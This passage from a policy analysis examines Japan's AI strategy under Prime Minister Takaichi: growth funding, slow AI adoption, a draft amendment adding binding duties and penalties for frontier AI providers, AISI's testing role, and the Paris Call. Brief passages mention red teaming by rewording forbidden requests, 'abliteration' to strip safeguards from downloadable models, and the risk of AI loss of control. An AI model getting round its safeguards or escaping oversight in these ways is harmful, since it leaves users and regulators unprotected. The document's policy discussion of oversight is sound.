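Japan's public debt is more than twice its annual output. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, called the strategy reckless and said it had no clear source of money, favoured big companies and would militarise the economy. The business magazine FACTA, in *連載･経済断影／金融市場を揺さぶる370兆円の成長戦略* (2026), reported that the government had withheld its actual spending plans for fear that long-term interest rates would rise.

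Takaichi replies that investment will make the economy grow faster than the debt. In the Cabinet Office's model, debt falls steadily as a share of output even with the extra 10 trillion yen a year, if the strategy has its full effect.

Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon and sits on the growth strategy council, pointed out how demanding that condition is. The model assumes that growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, rises to at least 1% a year from about 0.5%, where it has been for more than 20 years. In the government's second AI Basic Plan, faster AI adoption adds only 0.2 percentage points, less than half of that increase. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and another council member, thought the estimate would be higher once it took account of recent progress in AI agents and coding.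 He may well be right, but borrowing on that expectation is risky.

On 6 November Takaichi said that extra gains from selling the Bank of Japan's exchange-traded funds would help finance a new special account, according to 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示* (2026). These gains can pay for a start but can't provide lasting funding, because the bank can sell each fund only once.

Some of her advisers objected to the government choosing industries at all. Noriko Endo of Waseda University said the government could not force private companies to invest in the fields it picked, and should focus on deregulation and better rules. Hirano accepted strategic investment but wanted to know who would stop a failing project, and by what standard. She noted that venture capitalists lose money on most of their investments and succeed by dropping the weak ones early. She made an exception for supplies Japan needs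 in a crisis, since an industry can take decades to rebuild.

Takaichi promised regular checks and said the government would revise spending that failed to attract private investment. The November draft also set out a shorter list of priorities, including chips and physical AI. These steps are reasonable, but at the June meeting she did not say who would decide to end a programme. That is the hard part of Hirano's question, because ministries rarely volunteer to end their own.

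### The gap in models, and the gap in use

Whether specialised AI is the right choice depends on more than money. In the second plan, the government promises better Japanese foundation models (the large models on which other AI products are built), more data centres and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, but not a Japanese rival to the most capable general-purpose models. This limit is probably realistic, given the difference in investment.

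The risk is that general models keep improving until they do specialised work better than systems built for it. A Japanese hospital would then have to choose between the better foreign product and the domestic one, and the growth and security arguments would conflict. Even a successful Japanese medical system may run on an American or Chinese foundation model, and so still depend on a foreign supplier. Being able to switch models helps if one supplier withdraws, but not if all the good ones are in the same country. Japan has a stronger position in physical AI, since a foreign software company cannot easily copy Japan's suppliers of motors and sensors.

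Slow adoption may be the more immediate problem. 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) that only 8.9% of organisations in medicine, care and welfare, and 12.4% in logistics and transport, had introduced or were using generative AI. These are among the sectors where the labour shortage is worst and where the government most wants AI to help. Hirano argued that the government should put more money into getting AI into workplaces, because AI raises productivity only once people use it. She expected vertical AI to bring returns within a few years and chips and physical AI to take longer. But the investment figures are almost three times as high for chips as for vertical AI, although much of the chip money is for factories that serve customers worldwide.

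The government's answer is a set of plans due by the end of 2026. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked Furukawa to describe government, industry and daily life with AI in 2030, and Akazawa to prepare an action plan with quick results, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Physical AI businesses made more specific requests when they met Takaichi on 12 November. They wanted support for Japanese robots from development to mass production, and several years of help for customers who install them. She told Minoru Kiuchi, now the growth strategy minister, to reflect the requests in the year-end plan, 日本時事新聞 reported.

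## Whether voluntary rules are enough for the most capable AI

Even if Takaichi's investment plans succeed, Japan will run much of its government and industry on foreign AI models for years. Her government therefore must decide what it can require of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When she took office, the government could legally ask these companies to do many things but compel them to do almost nothing. In November 2026 officials drafted binding duties for them, which would be Japan's first clear break with the non-binding approach she brought to Takamatsu.

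### What the AI Promotion Act lets the government do

According to the Cabinet Office, the AI Promotion Act took effect in part on 4 June 2025 and in full on 1 September, seven weeks before Takaichi became prime minister. Most of the act is about promoting AI, but Kiuchi's outline also lists what the government can do about companies that develop or use it. The government writes guidelines that follow international norms, gathers information, and investigates cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies "shall cooperate" with the government's measures.

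The Act sets no penalty for refusing, which weakens that duty. Suppose officials learn that a chatbot has been telling users how to make a poison. They can investigate, ask the developer what went wrong and suggest a remedy. If the developer ignores them, the Act offers no stronger step. Officials can inform the public, which is probably their best way to influence a company that cares about its reputation.

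The experts who prepared the Act expected other laws to cover what it did not. Japan's privacy law applies to a company that mishandles personal data, criminal law to a person who uses AI to write malware, and medical-device law to diagnostic software. These laws do carry penalties, but each deals with a particular harm or industry. A general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid does not belong to any single industry, and there may be no offence to prosecute until someone misuses it.

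### Why a law without penalties, and what it leaves out

Officials can revise guidelines as the technology changes without needing a bill. For example, the G7 has already welcomed a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting system, in a statement from France's 2026 presidency that 総務省 (MIC) published in Japanese. A legal definition of a dangerous model written in early 2025 might well be out of date by now. The government also wanted more companies to develop and use AI in Japan and did not want to deter them.

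One argument against relying on voluntary rules is that they work least well when people other than the developer bear most of the risk. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, while the developer gains from releasing the model before its rivals do. Another argument is that voluntary rules depend on nearly every developer taking part, since attackers can pick the model with the weakest safeguards.

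A government that cannot test a model also has to rely on what the developer tells it, and even an honest developer may have missed something.

### What AISI can test

In Japan that testing would fall largely to AISI. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 led several governments to create AI safety institutes, and Japan opened its own three months later. According to Kiuchi, AISI's job is to study and set standards for safety assessments, develop ways to conduct them, and cooperate with similar institutes abroad. Its executive director in July 2025 was Akiko Murakami, a former IBM Japan researcher who was also chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan.

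In September 2024, AISI published one guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems and another to red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. Companies can use both to test their own systems. But AISI itself was still "developing its capabilities to perform such assessments" in mid-2025, and the AI Promotion Act gives it no power to make a developer hand over a model.

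Takaichi has since given AISI more to do. On 26 October 2026, after a run of cyberattacks had exposed large amounts of data held by Japanese companies, she told ministers to bring forward checks of the government's own systems, using highly capable AI to look for weaknesses and drawing on AISI's expertise. The Prime Minister's Office published her instructions. Searching ministry software for flaws overlaps with the separate job of judging whether a model is safe to release, because a team that has watched a model find holes in government systems has a good idea of what the same model could do for an attacker.

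### From a review to draft penalties

In her statement of 10 July 2026, on the Prime Minister's Office website, Takaichi said that highly capable AI could help solve Japan's problems but also brought new risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks. She promised an active review of the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate such AI. She also promised to strengthen AISI's functions and organisation, but did not mention penalties. The review's stated purpose implies that the existing arrangements did not let the government evaluate such AI well enough.

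Four months later, on 26 October, the government's expert panel on AI strategy met, and 日本時事新聞 reported plans for a working group to discuss amending the Act. On 11 November the group considered a draft that would put duties on companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). A fuller outline followed a week later.

| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 and the draft before it |
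|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Guidelines | A legal duty for providers of high-performance AI |
| Information | The government investigates and companies should cooperate | Providers must report to the government |
| If the government is not satisfied | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, and orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |

The outline is aimed at AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it covers foreign companies, 日本時事新聞 reported. For example, an American developer whose new model can find and exploit flaws in banking software would have to put safeguards in place and report to the Japanese government. If officials thought the safeguards were too weak, they could recommend or order changes. The developer would face a penalty only for failing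 to report or disobeying the order, not for the weak safeguards themselves.

This is a fairly mild form of binding rule. Companies can still choose their own methods, which keeps some of the flexibility that Japanese officials have long valued. But the government has to spot a weakness before it can order anyone to fix it, so the scheme depends on how well the government can evaluate models. The scheme has to cover foreign companies because they make most of the models in question, although it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Japan.

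Jiji Press reported the plan on 27 November in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Kyodo News, in a report that Chinese media relayed two days later, said the government had settled the outline of the amendment. It would require companies that develop or operate high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents. Kyodo gave the threat of AI going out of control as a reason for the change, a concern that goes beyond the misuse Takaichi spoke of in July. In 2016, MIC's panel expected loss of control only in the last of its four stages of AI development.

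The outline still has to become a bill and go through the LDP and the Diet before it can become law.

### Looser rules for using AI

While one group of experts drafts new duties, others are looking for rules to remove. In July Takaichi called for a fundamental review, across all ministries, of regulations written before AI. A new council under Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, first met on 22 October. It gave companies until 30 October to name regulations that hinder their use of AI, and it plans an interim summary by the end of the year, 日本時事新聞 reported. The review of the AI Promotion Act is also on its agenda.

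An expert panel took up the details on 24 November at the Digital Agency. According to 日本時事新聞, it is working on two problems:

- Japanese law reserves some work for people with a professional licence. The panel has to decide how much of that work AI may do.
- AI agents can now place orders and agree to contracts. If a company's agent orders more than its budget allows, somebody has to bear the cost, and the law does not clearly settle whether that is the company, the seller or the agent's supplier.

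The panel scheduled its next meeting for 3 December and intends to agree on a basic approach to regulation by the end of the year.

The government can tighten some AI rules and loosen others without much contradiction, because the proposed duties fall on the providers of a few very capable models, while the reforms are for the many businesses that want to use AI in ordinary work. A clear rule on who pays for an agent's mistake could even encourage companies to adopt agents, since they would know their risk. The two efforts could still conflict. If the government lets AI draft legal documents or assess tax returns, a fault in one underlying model could affect thousands of clients at once, which would strengthen the case for checking that model.

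### From Evian to the planned summit in Japan

Takaichi has pursued the same subject abroad. On 1 April 2026 she and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed that their countries needed to cooperate more closely on safety and security risks from AI models. Macron also supported her wish to hold an AI summit in Japan, according to a summary by 外務省 (2026), Japan's foreign ministry. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she attended the G7 summit at Evian in June, where the leaders held a working lunch on the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI. In July she told Onoda, then the AI minister, to work with the countries concerned to set an early date for the Japanese summit.

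G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October. AI had been an extra item at the Takamatsu meeting. This time AI security was one of only two topics, and the chair issued a statement on frontier AI safety that raised the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). A chair's statement commits the other governments to less than a joint declaration would.

Takaichi's language has changed more than the diplomatic forms have. She named no dangers in 2016, but on 9 November 2026 she told a meeting hosted by Macron, by video, that the most advanced AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control. She argued that countries have to work together because the effects cross borders, and that they should discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). Her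 ministry made the same point about borders ten years ago.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its main commitments are these:

- Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
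- Developers will disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they know of. They will build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Everyone will share information and take part in early-warning systems, and governments will give whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks.

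Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, but they make no specific promise to prevent it. A shutdown switch does not help either, because a developer has no control over copies running on other people's computers.

The published lists of signatories differ. The first, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan is not among them, but the Tokyo company Sakana AI is one of the ten companies listed, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements and the list was being updated. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, bringing the total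 to nine countries.

Press reports on 10 and 11 November still said that Japan had not joined. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) put Takaichi's failure to sign in its headline. The Dutch list is better evidence because it comes from a government that signed and is more recent than the Canadian one, so Japan has very probably joined. Some caution is needed, though, because the Dutch list omits Sakana AI without explanation. Neither government explains why Japan was missing from the first list.

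Before the Paris Call, on 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France did not sign, according to the full title of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) nonetheless credits that appeal, together with the Hiroshima process, with preparing the ground for cooperation. A signature on the Paris Call is therefore no evidence that a country, Japan included, signed the September declaration.

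The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories set no shared risk limits, such as a level of ability in designing biological weapons at which every developer would have to stop. The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

CeSIA has a point, but one clause could gain force over time. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise adds little in a country with only voluntary guidelines, but it will cover legal duties if Japan passes its amendment.

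### Compliance, access and investment

Supporters of voluntary rules can point to companies' participation. The G7 statement from France's presidency records a large increase in private-sector involvement in the Hiroshima reporting system. But these companies report on themselves, so their reports do not prove that they follow the code. Companies can also choose which schemes to join. Google signed up to share information under the Hiroshima process but is missing from the Paris Call. The evidence so far suggests that large developers will describe their safety work when asked, but it gives little indication of what they would do if a safety measure meant delaying a valuable product.

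The critics have the stronger argument on access to models. AISI cannot require developers to let it test a model, and the Paris Call leaves them plenty of room to decide when outside testing is appropriate. Takaichi's own reason for reviewing the Act was that the government needs to be able to evaluate highly capable AI. The November outline would help by requiring reports, but developers would write those reports themselves. To check them, AISI would need to use the model, preferably before release and with some of the safeguards switched off, so that testers could learn what it can do and not just how well it refuses. Developers might agree to this voluntarily, but a legal right to access would be more dependable, provided AISI could keep what it received secure.

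The effect on investment is the hardest of these disputes to judge. Japan attracted little private AI investment in 2024, before it had any AI law, so light regulation was not enough to bring the money in. Binding rules could still discourage investment. The companies that signed the Paris Call endorsed a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which suggests that they can accept some rules, although endorsing a declaration is easy.

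The more realistic danger for Japan may be that foreign developers who find the reporting duties troublesome release their newest models there some months late, which would put Japanese companies further behind in using AI. Much will depend on where officials set the performance threshold. If it is high, the duties will apply to only a handful of developers, nearly all of them foreign and already used to safety testing. A low threshold could also include a Japanese start-up that adapts someone else's model for hospitals or shipyards, and the duties would then burden the vertical AI that Takaichi most wants to promote.
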